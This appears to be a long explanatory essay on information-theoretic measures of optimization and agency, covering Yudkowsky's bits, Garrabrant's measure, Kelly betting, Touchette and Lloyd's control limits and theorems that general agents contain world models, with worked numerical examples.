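The measure needs only an ordering, but we have to know which ordering to use. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses scores 30 bits if we decide afterwards that it was the preferred one. Yudkowsky answers with a compression test, in which a message describing a mind's goals and power should shorten the description of what we observe later. Naming one sequence of 30 tosses as the goal takes 30 binary digits, so treating those tosses as the work of an optimizer does not shorten the description.

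He also claims that the score measures how strongly an outcome supports the hypothesis that an optimizer produced it. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this depends on what optimizers usually achieve. If every possible optimizer would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce one at least as good only once in 1,024 tries.

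Yudkowsky's bits also don't always add up as Shannon's do. Suppose two independent tasks each have eight equally likely results, worth 0 to 7 points, and only the total matters. Getting 6 points in one task scores 2 bits. Getting 6 in both gives 12 points, which 6 of the 64 combinations equal or beat, so the joint score is 3.4 bits, not 4. The scores would add up if "at least as good" meant at least as good in both tasks, but then some combinations could not be ranked against each other.

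### When a worse action gets a higher score

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel found an example in which averaging the bits gives the worse action a higher score. There are three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4, all equally likely by default, so the default has an expected utility of 2.33. One action always produces the middle outcome and has an expected utility of 3. The other produces the worst or the best outcome with equal probability and has an expected utility of 2.

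The three outcomes score 0, 0.585 and 1.585 bits, so the safe action scores 0.585 and the gamble scores half of 1.585, or 0.792. The default averages 0.723 bits. In this example, the safe action therefore scores less than the default even though it improves on it, and the gamble scores more even though it makes things worse.

The ranking also depends on the default distribution. If the three outcomes had default probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the safe action would score 2.32 bits and the gamble 1.66, although the preferences are unchanged. Averaging the bits treats them as utilities, and the default distribution determines how far apart those utilities are.

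Alex Altair, who has worked on a theory of optimization for several years, argues in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that this need not be a defect, because optimization only moves the world up an ordering. He says agents also need utilities, because they have to choose between gambles, but gradient descent and natural selection do not need them. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) replies that most real environments are uncertain, that comparing optimizers in them requires numerical values for outcomes, and that a purely ordinal concept may be of little use if we must add such values to measure it.

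### Three ways to bring in utility

Utility has no natural zero or unit, and any measure of optimization that uses it has to account for this. According to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, someone whose choices between gambles meet certain conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. But adding a constant to all the utilities, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves every choice the same, so neither should change the amount of optimization.

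MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel first tried measuring utility from the worst outcome. They asked what fraction of the default's expected utility, above that minimum, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and took minus the logarithm. They rejected the measure because a terrible outcome could change the scores even if it never happens. Suppose a robot tidies a room that would otherwise be tidy only one time in 2,048. If tidy and untidy are the only outcomes, all the utility above the minimum comes from the tidy room, so the robot scores zero. Adding an impossible outcome a thousand times as bad raises its score to about 11 bits. (The two authors say that such an outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but their formula moves it the other way, towards Yudkowsky's measure.)

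John Wentworth, the johnswentworth of the earlier discussion of channel capacity, took a different approach in 2021. He turned the utility function u into a probability distribution q that gives better outcomes higher probabilities. In base 2,

q(x) = 2^(u(x))/Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An ideal code designed for q gives outcome x a codeword of length log₂ Z − u(x). Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing the average number of digits needed to describe the outcome with this code. For example, a builder with a pile of lumber makes the world easier to describe in a code designed for worlds that contain a house.

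In the example with three outcomes, Z is 1 + 8 + 16 = 25, and the codewords have lengths of 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The average length is 1.64 bits for the safe action and 2.64 for the gamble. Wentworth splits the average length into the entropy of the outcome and its relative entropy to q. Both actions have a relative entropy of 1.64 bits here, so the gamble's extra bit comes entirely from the entropy of its outcome. An optimizer that cannot change the entropy can shorten the average length only by bringing the world's probabilities closer to q.

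The difference of 1 bit between the actions is the difference between their expected utilities, 3 and 2. If we double all the utilities, the difference doubles to 2 bits, although the preferences stay the same. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel accept the equivalence but conclude that these bits are only utility under another name. A commenter suggested that the scale might have a meaning for real systems, because they choose better options more often but not always, and how consistently they do so could set the unit. One of the authors agreed that this was possible, but asked where the scale would come from.

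Altair had already looked for a mathematical version of Yudkowsky's idea in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), and tentatively suggested measuring optimization by how fast expected utility rises relative to its current size. For a single action, this corresponds to the gain in expected utility over the default, divided by the absolute value of the default's expected utility. The safe action scores 0.67/2.33, or 0.29. Adding 10 to every utility reduces the score to 0.05, so the measure depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

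### Seven requirements and a theorem

In August 2023 MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what they wanted from a measure:

- Continuity: small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes in the score.
- Scaling: multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
- Translation: adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
- Zero: an action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
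- Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
- Convex-linearity: a random choice between two actions gets the average of their scores, weighted by the probability of each.
- The measure must be interesting and not weird.

"Interesting" meant that the measure should offer insights that are hard to get directly from utilities. They proved that only a rescaled expected utility meets the other six requirements.

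By convex-linearity, an action's score must be the average of some score f(x) for its outcomes. Strict monotonicity then implies that f ranks all gambles in the same order as the utility function u. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two functions that do this can differ only in zero and unit, so f must equal k × u + c for some positive k. The zero requirement fixes c, which leaves

score = k × (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default).

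The factor k may depend on the default and the preferences, and it must cancel any change of unit. One choice is to divide by the difference between the best and worst utilities. In the example, the safe action then scores 0.67/4, or 0.17, and the gamble scores −0.08.

The theorem does not make the six requirements contradictory. A clever choice of k might still be interesting, though the authors call the result moderately strong evidence against this. Two suggestions in the comments on their earlier post belong to the same family. One divides the gain by the standard deviation of utility under the default, which gives the safe action 0.39, and the other divides by the largest possible gain, which gives 0.40. Both are sensible ways to report a gain in utility, but neither adds much to the idea of expected utility.

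Some readers rejected the requirements themselves. One compared taking a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity gives it the higher score, although the robbery may be harder to carry out. The objection is that a measure of optimization should perhaps reflect how difficult a result is to achieve rather than how desirable it is. One reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization.

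Convex-linearity is also easy to question, because entropy itself does not satisfy it. A coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails each have zero entropy, but tossing one of the two at random gives 1 bit. The requirement was meant to treat optimization like entropy, as an average over outcomes. But the surprisals averaged in entropy change with the distribution, whereas f stays the same for every action.

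### Garrabrant's least disturbance

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity. It starts from the relative entropy between the default distribution p and another distribution, as a measure of how much the world has been disturbed. An action's score is the smallest disturbance that would do at least as well:

score = min D(p‖p′),

where the minimum runs over all distributions p′ with at least the action's expected utility. An action that causes a great deal of change gets no credit for the part it did not need.

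For the safe action, the smallest disturbance that reaches an expected utility of 3 gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. This distribution's relative entropy from the default is 0.138 bits. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is minus the smallest disturbance that would bring the result back to the default's expected utility. The gamble's score is −0.020 bits.

| Measure | Safe action | Gamble | Default |
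|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Yudkowsky | 0.585 | 0.792 | 0.723 |
| Wentworth, digits saved compared with the default | 0.667 | −0.333 | 0 |
| Altair (2012) | 0.286 | −0.143 | 0 |
| Gain divided by the range of utilities | 0.167 | −0.083 | 0 |
| Garrabrant | 0.138 | −0.020 | 0 |

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that Garrabrant's measure meets the first five requirements, and they consider it interesting and not obviously weird. However, a robot that always tidies the room gets an infinite score, because a code for a room that is always tidy has no codeword for an untidy one. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time scores 6.6 bits, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time scores 10. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel note that relative entropy is only one possible measure of disturbance. Reversing its two distributions would give the perfect robot 11 bits,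 the same as Yudkowsky's measure.

### The choice of default

Apart from Wentworth's, all these scores depend on the default distribution. Suppose a program is meant to print the smallest number it can, and it prints 0. It scores 33 bits if the alternatives are all the numbers with up to ten digits, and 66 bits if they are all the numbers with up to twenty, although the task is no harder. Weighting outcomes by a realistic default avoids the worst of these cases. Otherwise, as one commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out, we could credit anyone with enormous optimization power for not breaking the laws of physics, just by listing many ways to break them.

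In the same discussion, Garrett Baker objected that probabilities describe what an observer knows. Someone who understands exactly how an optimizer works is not surprised by what it achieves, so on this view nothing would count as an optimizer to an observer who knew everything. Altair replied that the measure is of how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer. Learning that there is one removes the observer's surprise but does not change the value of this measure.

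Another participant made the same point with the tidying robot. The robot scores 11 bits because the room would be tidy only one time in 2,048 without it. The score rises as we become more certain that the room would stay untidy without the robot. We could avoid talking about imaginary worlds by setting up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without.

The experiment works well for robots, but it requires us to identify the optimizer and remove it. That is difficult for natural selection, which has no separate part to remove. Even imagining the removal can be difficult. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through an unfamiliar city. You can't predict the turns, but you expect to arrive. To measure your friend's optimization power, you would have to imagine the car turning at random, which means forgetting your friend's aim while keeping everything else you know.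 These requirements make the measure more useful for checking a supposed optimizer than for finding one.

One critic in the discussion argued that choosing the default distribution is nearly the whole problem. Getting a bottle of water is easy if one is next to you and extremely hard if you must build it from scattered molecules. A default distribution can reflect this difference only if we already know which results are easy in which surroundings, which is close to what we wanted to learn from the measure.

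Altair accepts much of this in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023). He imagines space probes that land on a cloudy planet and roll to the bottom of a crater. Their final positions would surprise someone who knew nothing about the surface, but not someone who knew about the crater. For a rocket that returns to Earth, the default could be any position in the surrounding space, any outcome that releases the same amount of energy, or any orbit with that energy from the same starting point. Each default gives a different number of bits. He concludes that there is not always one objective answer, because the score depends on what one wants to compare the system with.

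In *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), Altair suggests subtracting the average result over many starting conditions, so that a system gets credit only for what it does beyond its usual behavior. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* describes a reference agent, for instance one that never interferes, whose results supply the default at each moment. Both suggestions make the choice of default explicit, but someone still has to choose the starting conditions or the agent. Altair has also considered Kolmogorov complexity as a measure that doesn't depend on an observer's beliefs. By this measure, a system would be optimizing if it made its state describable by a shorter program. He said he was still working on the mathematics.

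### Random tries and structured search

None of these authors compares the measures with the standard drawn earlier from Shannon's two theorems, which requires an independent task, achievability, a converse and a wide range of cases. Yudkowsky's measure comes closest to meeting it, because it gives the average number of random tries needed to do as well, a quantity that can be defined without mentioning bits. If each try succeeds with probability 2^(−b), the average is exactly 2^b, so matching the robot's 11 bits by chance would take 2,048 tries on average.

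Blind search also has something like a converse. Suppose exactly one of N equally likely options is right, and a failed try reveals only that it failed. Then no strategy can find the right option in fewer than (N + 1)/2 tries on average. A searcher who never repeats an option achieves this average, which is about half that of random sampling with replacement.

But most interesting optimizers do not search blindly. Suppose a lock has 20 switches and one correct setting, which by default has a probability of about one in a million. Finding that setting scores 20 bits and takes about a million random tries. If a display shows how many switches are in the right position, someone can test them one by one and open the lock in at most 21 tries. Someone who already knows the setting needs only one. The score is 20 bits in all three cases, so it does not set a minimum number of tries. In Shannon's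 converse for compression, the number of codewords limits every possible encoder, but the figure of 2^b tries applies only to searchers who cannot use the structure of the problem.

A commenter in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) made a similar point with two computing problems. One is subtraction, and the other is finding values that make a logical formula true, for which no known method is fast in all cases. The problems can be set up so that a random answer is equally likely to be right for either. A pocket calculator would then score as high for subtracting as a remarkable algorithm would for solving the formula.

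Yudkowsky replies to such objections that effort is a separate quantity. In *Optimization* he suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used, and describes intelligence as efficient optimization. This ratio would distinguish the fast lock-opener from the slow one, but it needs a unit for resources, and it doesn't show how many bits of optimization a given amount of resources can produce.

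Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, include the effort in the definition itself. They measure problems, not optimizers. The difficulty of a problem is the smallest possible value of

program length + log₂(running time),

over all programs that print a solution together with a proof that it is correct. Without the proof, the shortest program for many problems would just print the answer. The sum treats knowledge and search alike. Writing a typical answer among N candidates into the program takes about log₂ N digits, while leaving it out and checking every candidate takes about N steps, which also adds log₂ N.

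This definition covers every search method, including structured ones, so it resembles the operational definition of capacity, but it has no formula for its value. Alpcan and colleagues prove that the difficulty of a problem with N candidates is at most about log₂ N, plus a constant, if listing the candidates takes little time. Their general lower bound grows only with the logarithm of the length of the problem's description. For a problem with 100 variables and 2,000 possible values for each, log₂ N is about 1,097 bits, but the description may be short enough for the lower bound to be around 10. In that case, the bounds only place the difficulty between roughly 10 and 1,097 bits, whereas achievability and the converse meet at a single number in Shannon's theorems.

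Garrabrant's measure has no comparable task, but the version with the two distributions reversed does. The reversed version determines how fast the chance of matching an action by luck shrinks over many independent runs of the default. For the safe action it is 0.123 bits, so the chance that the default's average utility reaches 3 eventually halves with about every eight further runs. This is a theorem of large deviations theory, with matching upper and lower bounds. But like the count of random tries, it describes a process that is not directed at any goal.

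### Optimization in several steps

The 2023 work followed Shannon's axiomatic approach rather than his coding theorems. It listed desirable properties and proved which formulas have them, but did not look for a task whose limit the formula would give. It also left out a rule for combining several events, the kind of axiom that did most to single out entropy. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel noticed this and considered sequences of optimization steps the most interesting direction for further work. One rule they mention is that the score for going from one distribution to a third should equal the sum of the scores for going from the first to the second and from the second to the third.

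Garrabrant's measure breaks this rule. If one step raises the probability of success from 50% to 75% and another raises it to 90%, the steps score 0.21 and 0.13 bits, a total of 0.34, but a single step from 50% to 90% scores 0.74. The gain in expected utility divided by the range of utilities satisfies the rule, and so does the change in Yudkowsky's bits between two states, provided the default stays the same. Altair proposes to reserve the term "optimization power" for the number of these bits gained per unit of time. The rule would not be enough to choose between measures, since very different ones satisfy it.

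By October 2026 nobody appeared to have published a coding theorem for any of these measures, or a set of axioms that singles one out. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel said in 2023 that they did not plan to continue and invited others to take over. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* proposes the more limited project of finding out when an ordering of states is enough to rank whole sequences of states without giving them numerical values.

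## Theorems that limit what an agent can achieve

Several theorems limit how well any agent could do a particular task, such as betting, steering a machine or carrying out instructions. They start from the task rather than from a measure of optimization, and in some of them the limit is a quantity that Shannon had already defined.

### A gambler with a tip

In the 1950s some engineers designed radar detectors to maximize Shannon's rate of transmission, although radar involves no coding. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered this unjustified without further analysis, because only the coding theorem had given the rate a meaning. He looked for a meaning that did not depend on codes, using the example of a gambler who learns the results of games over a private wire while he can still bet on them. He decided against assigning a loss to every confusion between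 symbols, because the average loss would generally depend on things outside the channel and would not equal Shannon's rate.

Suppose the teams are equally matched, so that the gambler can bet at even odds, and the tip is right 89% of the time. Betting everything each time gives the highest expected capital, which grows by a factor of 1.78 per bet, but a single wrong tip ruins the gambler. After 100 bets, the chance of having any money left is about 1 in 115,000. If the gambler instead bets a fixed fraction f of the capital, a right tip multiplies the capital by 1 + f and a wrong one by 1 − f. By the law of large numbers, the long-run growth rate is

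G = 0.89 log₂(1 + f) + 0.11 log₂(1 − f)

doublings per bet. The best fraction is 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78, which gives 0.5 doublings per bet. This is also the mutual information between the tip and the result. A gambler who bets half as much gets only 0.34 doublings, and one who bets 99.9% of the capital each time gradually loses it.

Kelly proved the same for any number of outcomes. At fair odds, a bet on an outcome with probability p(x) returns 1/p(x) times the stake. If the gambler puts a fraction b(x|y) of the capital on outcome x after receiving tip y, the growth rate is

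Σ p(x,y) log₂(b(x|y)/p(x)) = I(X;Y) − the average of D(p(x|y)‖b(x|y)).

Relative entropy is never negative, so no way of dividing the capital achieves more than I(X;Y). Betting in proportion to the probabilities given the tip makes the relative entropy zero and reaches this limit.

This theorem comes close to the standard set by Shannon's two coding theorems. People understand the goal of making money grow without knowing information theory, and the proof has both an achievability half and a converse. The result is also fairly general, since the tip still adds exactly I(X;Y) to the growth rate when the odds are unfair, as long as the bookmaker takes no cut. A cut can reduce the tip's value. For example, if a winning one-dollar bet returns $1.90 instead of $2, the same tip adds 0.44 doublings per bet.

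The theorem requires the gambler to reinvest. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, and mutual information no longer measures what a tip is worth to him. For example, a tip that is right 89% of the time carries 0.5 bits, as does a tip that gives the result with certainty half the time and is otherwise blank. Each is worth 0.5 doublings per bet to someone who reinvests. But the gambler with the weekly dollar earns an average of 78 cents per bet with the first tip and 50 cents with the second.

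### A "coding theorem of value"

*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026) applies the same mathematics to any resource that an agent can reinvest, such as computing power or a budget that grows when the agent does well. According to the preprint's "coding theorem of value", perceiving the world X through a signal Y can raise the resource's growth rate by at most the mutual information I(X;Y). An agent reaches this limit by dividing the resource among the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities given the signal.

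Qian concedes that this is "generalized Kelly", and that Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved the bound for investors in 1988. The preprint also cites a 1961 proof by Leo Breiman that the gambler's strategy is optimal in the long run. Kelly had compared that strategy only with ones that always divide the capital the same way after the same tip.

The preprint also calculates the growth lost to false beliefs, which is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the believed ones. If the tips are right 89% of the time but a gambler believes they are right 99% of the time, the gambler bets 98% of the capital and gives up 0.24 doublings per bet, about half of the possible growth. A gambler who believes the tips are right 99.9% of the time loses money.

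The first four versions of the preprint included a limit for groups, which would have been new. They claimed that the growth rates of several agents could not add up to more than the information the agents jointly have about the world. An outside reader found a counterexample. If two gamblers each learn every result of a fair coin toss in advance, both double their money with every bet. Their growth rates add up to 2, but a toss has an entropy of only 1 bit. The fifth version limits only a group that pools its resources and its information, and such a group is in effect a single agent. (The section on the theory's limits still contains the old inequality.)

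Qian also tested the theorem on language models. Across 30 combinations of model and subject area, growth rose almost one for one with mutual information (slope 0.935). This is weak evidence about agents, because the models only answered test questions, and the growth rates are those of an imaginary gambler who bets using their answers. Qian acknowledges that growth and mutual information are equal by arithmetic on the questions used to estimate the error rates. The results on new questions therefore mainly show that each model's pattern of errors was stable.

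### Steering a system

Unlike a gambler, a controller changes the system it observes. Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit for controllers in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), then stated and proved it more clearly in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004).

A system starts in state X, the controller takes an action C, and the system moves to a new state X′. A blind controller, such as a timer on a heater, chooses C without any information about X. A sensing controller, such as a thermostat, lets C depend on X. For any controller,

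H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C),

where B is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind controller could achieve from any distribution of starting states. In other words, each bit of information about the system lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

The proof treats each action separately. When the controller takes a particular action c, it acts like a blind controller whose system starts with the distribution of X given c, so it removes at most B bits from H(X|c). Averaging over the actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B. Since H(X′) is at least H(X′|C), the total reduction is at most H(X) − H(X|C) + B, which is the limit.

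Suppose the system is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Neither action reduces the entropy of any distribution, so B is 0. If a sensor reads the bit with an 11% chance of error and the controller flips the bit whenever the reading is 1, the bit ends up as 0 with probability 0.89, and its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.5. The reading carries 0.5 bits of information about the state, so this is the largest reduction the theorem allows.

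The definition of B has to cover all starting distributions, because otherwise one bit of information could remove more than one extra bit of entropy. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, and a controller can pull one of two levers. The first lever moves the ball to box 1 if it is in box 2, and otherwise leaves it where it is. The second moves it from box 3 or 4 to box 1, from box 1 to box 3, and from box 2 to box 4. With one pull, a blind controller can reduce the entropy only from 2 bits to 1.5. A controller who knows whether the ball is in one of boxes 1 and 2 or one of boxes 3 and 4 can always bring it to box 1, so one bit of information removes an extra 1.5 bits of entropy. The theorem still holds because B is 1 bit, which is the entropy the first lever removes when the ball is equally likely to be in box 1 or 2.

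Reaching the limit can depend on how the controller responds to its measurement. Suppose a room's deviation from the right temperature and the thermostat's measurement error are both normally distributed with the same variance, so that a reading carries half a bit of information about the deviation. By Touchette and Lloyd's formulas, correcting the whole measured deviation removes no entropy, because it replaces the deviation with the measurement error. Correcting half of it removes half a bit, the most the theorem allows.

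Sometimes no response to the sensor reaches the limit. If the single bit starts as 1 only one time in ten, the same sensor still provides about 0.20 bits of information. But a reading of 1 is now wrong slightly more often than right, so the controller does best to ignore the sensor and removes no entropy. A controller that handles long blocks of bits can come close to the limit, but only if it can rearrange the possible blocks in any way. It can then move the typical starting blocks for each reading into the same small set, by the same counting argument as in compression. Sensing is useless in a system that does not respond to its controls.

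The theorem's converse is therefore very general, but achievability depends on the system. The converse is useful by itself. Touchette and Lloyd applied it to chaotic systems, in which small differences grow with every step. If every available action doubles the range of possible positions, the controller needs at least 1 bit per step to stop the range from growing.

*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes that the inequality applies to a single action and mentions a similar result for the physical entropy of systems under repeated control.

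### Lower entropy is not yet a goal

Unlike the gambler's task, the controller's task is defined in terms of entropy. By the compression theorem, it can also be stated as reducing the number of digits needed to record the final states of many such systems. But few agents want only that. In the one-bit example, a controller that makes the bit 1 with probability 0.89 removes as much entropy as one that makes it 0 with the same probability, even if only 0 is useful. A thermostat that holds every room at exactly 45°C removes a lot of entropy but makes the rooms unbearable. Warming every room by ten degrees may be just what people want, but it leaves the entropy unchanged, and shuffling a deck of cards is meant to increase it. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledged that control takes more than limiting entropy, although they considered the ability to limit it a prerequisite.

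Wentworth's decomposition, described in the previous section, splits expected utility into a part that comes from the entropy of the outcome and a part that depends on which outcomes are better. The controller's theorem limits only the first part. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Jean-Charles Delvenne and Henrik Sandberg extended the analysis to more general convex cost functions.

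When a controller has only one chance to reach a goal, maximal leakage, the measure from computer security, limits how much a sensor can improve its chance of success. With the sensor, that chance is at most 2^L times the chance of the best controller without it, where L is the maximal leakage in bits. This follows from the same argument that limits an attacker's guesses. For every sensor, some task reaches the limit, such as setting a dial to match the current state when several states are equally likely.

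The sensor that is wrong 11% of the time leaks 0.83 bits, the same as the channel that flips 11% of bits, so sensing can raise the chance of success by a factor of at most 1.78. The one-bit controller reaches this limit, since sensing raises its chance of ending at 0 from 50% to 89%. The same sensor is therefore worth 0.5 bits if the goal is low entropy and 0.83 bits if the goal is a particular result.

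This limit has an independently defined task, a proof that the limit can be achieved, and a converse showing that it cannot be exceeded. It holds for any goal that the controller can either reach or miss. But like the limits for the gambler and for entropy, it measures the value of a source of information to an ideal user, not how strongly a particular agent pursues its goals.

### Agents that can follow many instructions

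Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must contain an accurate model of its environment to reliably achieve many different goals.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Each action has fixed probabilities of leading from one state to another. The agent can see the current state and does not choose at random. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can give the agent goals and see its choices can then estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

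√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, suppose a robot's push opens a certain door with probability 0.89. We ask the robot either to press a red button and then open the door at most k times in 100 pushes, or to press a blue button and then open it more than k times. A competent robot presses blue if k is 50 and red if k is 99. If we try every k, a perfect robot switches buttons near 89, so we can estimate the probability from where it switches. Goals of this kind have 201 subgoals. If the robot always achieves at least 90% of the best possible chance of success, the theorem guarantees that our estimate is within 0.033 of the true probability.

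Halving the error requires goals about four times as long. The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If the door jams once in 1,000 pushes, the same goals allow an error of up to 0.0033, more than three times the probability of a jam, so the robot may have almost no information about jams.

Richens and colleagues also proved that agents whose goals concern only the next state do not need a model. An observer cannot narrow down the transition probabilities at all from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. For instance, if all actions have the same effect, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

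They tested the theorem in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe. For random agents, δ must be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin to decide which button to press always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment. The guarantee is also weaker, with an error bound of about 0.055 instead of 0.033 for the robot with the door. Cifuentes also shows that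 the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

The theorem resembles a converse, because it shows that no agent can be widely competent without a certain amount of knowledge. It has no matching achievability result. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with a perfect model could in principle plan for any goal, but they do not calculate how well an agent can do with a model of a given accuracy. They also caution that the theorem proves only that the agent's choices contain the model, not that the agent plans with it.

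It is still a stronger result than Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 "good regulator theorem", which people often cite for the claim that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that Conant and Ashby proved only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that minimizes entropy does not choose its actions at random. Such a regulator could take the same action in every state, so it need not be a model of the system.

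### Definitions of intelligence and goal-directedness

None of these theorems gives an agent a score. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one that they called universal intelligence,

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V,

where the sum runs over all environments that a computer program could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that simulates it. An agent scores well if it earns high rewards in many environments, and simple environments count most.

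AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had already described, has the highest possible score almost by definition, since it chooses the actions that maximize expected reward under the same weights. There is no separate formula for the maximum, and no computer can run AIXI or calculate the scores exactly. The scores also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that the right choice of language can bring the score of any agent that a computer can run arbitrarily close to the maximum. The definition covers an enormous range of environments, but it gives no limit that anyone could check an agent against.

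In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues measure how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal. For each level of success at the goal, they take the most random behavior that achieves that level, and then select whichever of these behaviors best predicts what the system does. The system's maximum-entropy goal-directedness is the average improvement in log probability of this behavior's predictions over a prediction that treats all the system's options as equally likely.

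The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.28 bits (0.19 nats, the unit the paper uses), and if it always does, it scores 1 bit. At 89% the score is 0.5 bits, the same as the gambler's growth rate and the controller's reduction in entropy.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that rescaling the utilities does not change the score, and that the score is zero if the system cannot affect its supposed goal. The score is at most the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. Because this maximum depends on the size of the problem, an animal with more paths to choose from can score higher without being any better at finding food. A mouse that avoids the cheese 89% of the time also scores 0.5 bits, although the paper suggests giving such behavior a negative sign.

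Another of their theorems resembles the data-processing inequality. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, it is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the outcome. An observer can therefore sometimes find evidence of a goal before the outcome occurs.

For a single decision by a system that does better than chance, the measure is the reversed version of Garrabrant's measure, with a random choice of action as the default, so the theorem from large deviations theory also applies. The chance that a mouse moving at random finds the cheese at least 89% of the time shrinks roughly as 2^(−0.5n) over n trials. The result gives the score a precise meaning as evidence that the mouse is not moving at random, but it does not limit how well a mouse can do.

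*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* proposes "bi-predictability", the fraction of the total uncertainty in an agent's observations, actions and outcomes that becomes shared predictability. The preprint claims that this fraction has a lower maximum in classical systems than in quantum ones, and that an agent's responsive actions push it below the classical maximum. Such bounds may help distinguish agents from other systems, but they do not determine how well an agent can do at any task.

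## Should definitions of agency have to meet this standard?

A rough definition of agency may be enough to describe a mouse or a thermostat, but John Wentworth argued in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), a post on LessWrong, that rough definitions fail once something powerful starts to optimize for them. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a stand-in for what people want stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In a story he retells, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made, so it made tiny, useless ones. When the planners rewarded total weight instead, the factory made lumps of steel.

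### Definitions that hold under pressure

Wentworth calls a mathematical definition that survives such pressure a "True Name", and his example is mutual information. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio, so they make the correlation between its internal signals and its radio signal zero. An eavesdropper may still learn something from more complicated statistics. If the engineers instead make the mutual information zero, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the internal signals from the radio signal.

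For instance, suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio signal is its square. The correlation is zero, because the radio signal is the same for −1 and 1. But the mutual information is 0.918 bits, and an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows the internal signal is 0.

To recognize a True Name, Wentworth wants mathematical and empirical proof that whatever fits the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. In a comment, he gave the example of force, which we can measure by how far a spring stretches but trust mainly because it reliably equals mass times acceleration. He thinks we usually trust mathematical concepts such as probability and information mainly because a proof relates them to something else, ideally with experimental support. This requirement is weaker than the standard drawn from Shannon's two theorems, since the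 proof need not give the limit of any task.

One reader objected that engineers can never confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. If two independent coins are each flipped three times and both give heads, heads, tails, the mutual information estimated from those flips is 0.918 bits, as much as in the radio example. Any physical link between two parts of a device also makes an exact zero practically impossible.

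Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalization, not approximation. If a proxy for utility is within 0.1 of the true value everywhere, maximizing the proxy gives a result within 0.2 of the best possible. The result can be much worse only if the proxy is badly wrong somewhere. He added that engineers can design a device that leaks almost no information even if they cannot calculate the mutual information for every possible device. Similarly, programmers can write programs that halt, although no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will.

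The reply works for mutual information because a theorem covers values near zero. By Pinsker's inequality, if the mutual information between a secret and everything the eavesdropper records is 0.0001 bits, the recording cannot raise the chance of guessing the secret by more than 0.6 percentage points. A correlation near zero gives no such guarantee. The theorem doesn't cover leaks that the engineers left out of their model, such as vibrations. At larger values, mutual information can mislead about how dangerous a leak is, as Smith's two programs showed, so it is a True Name only for revealing nothing.

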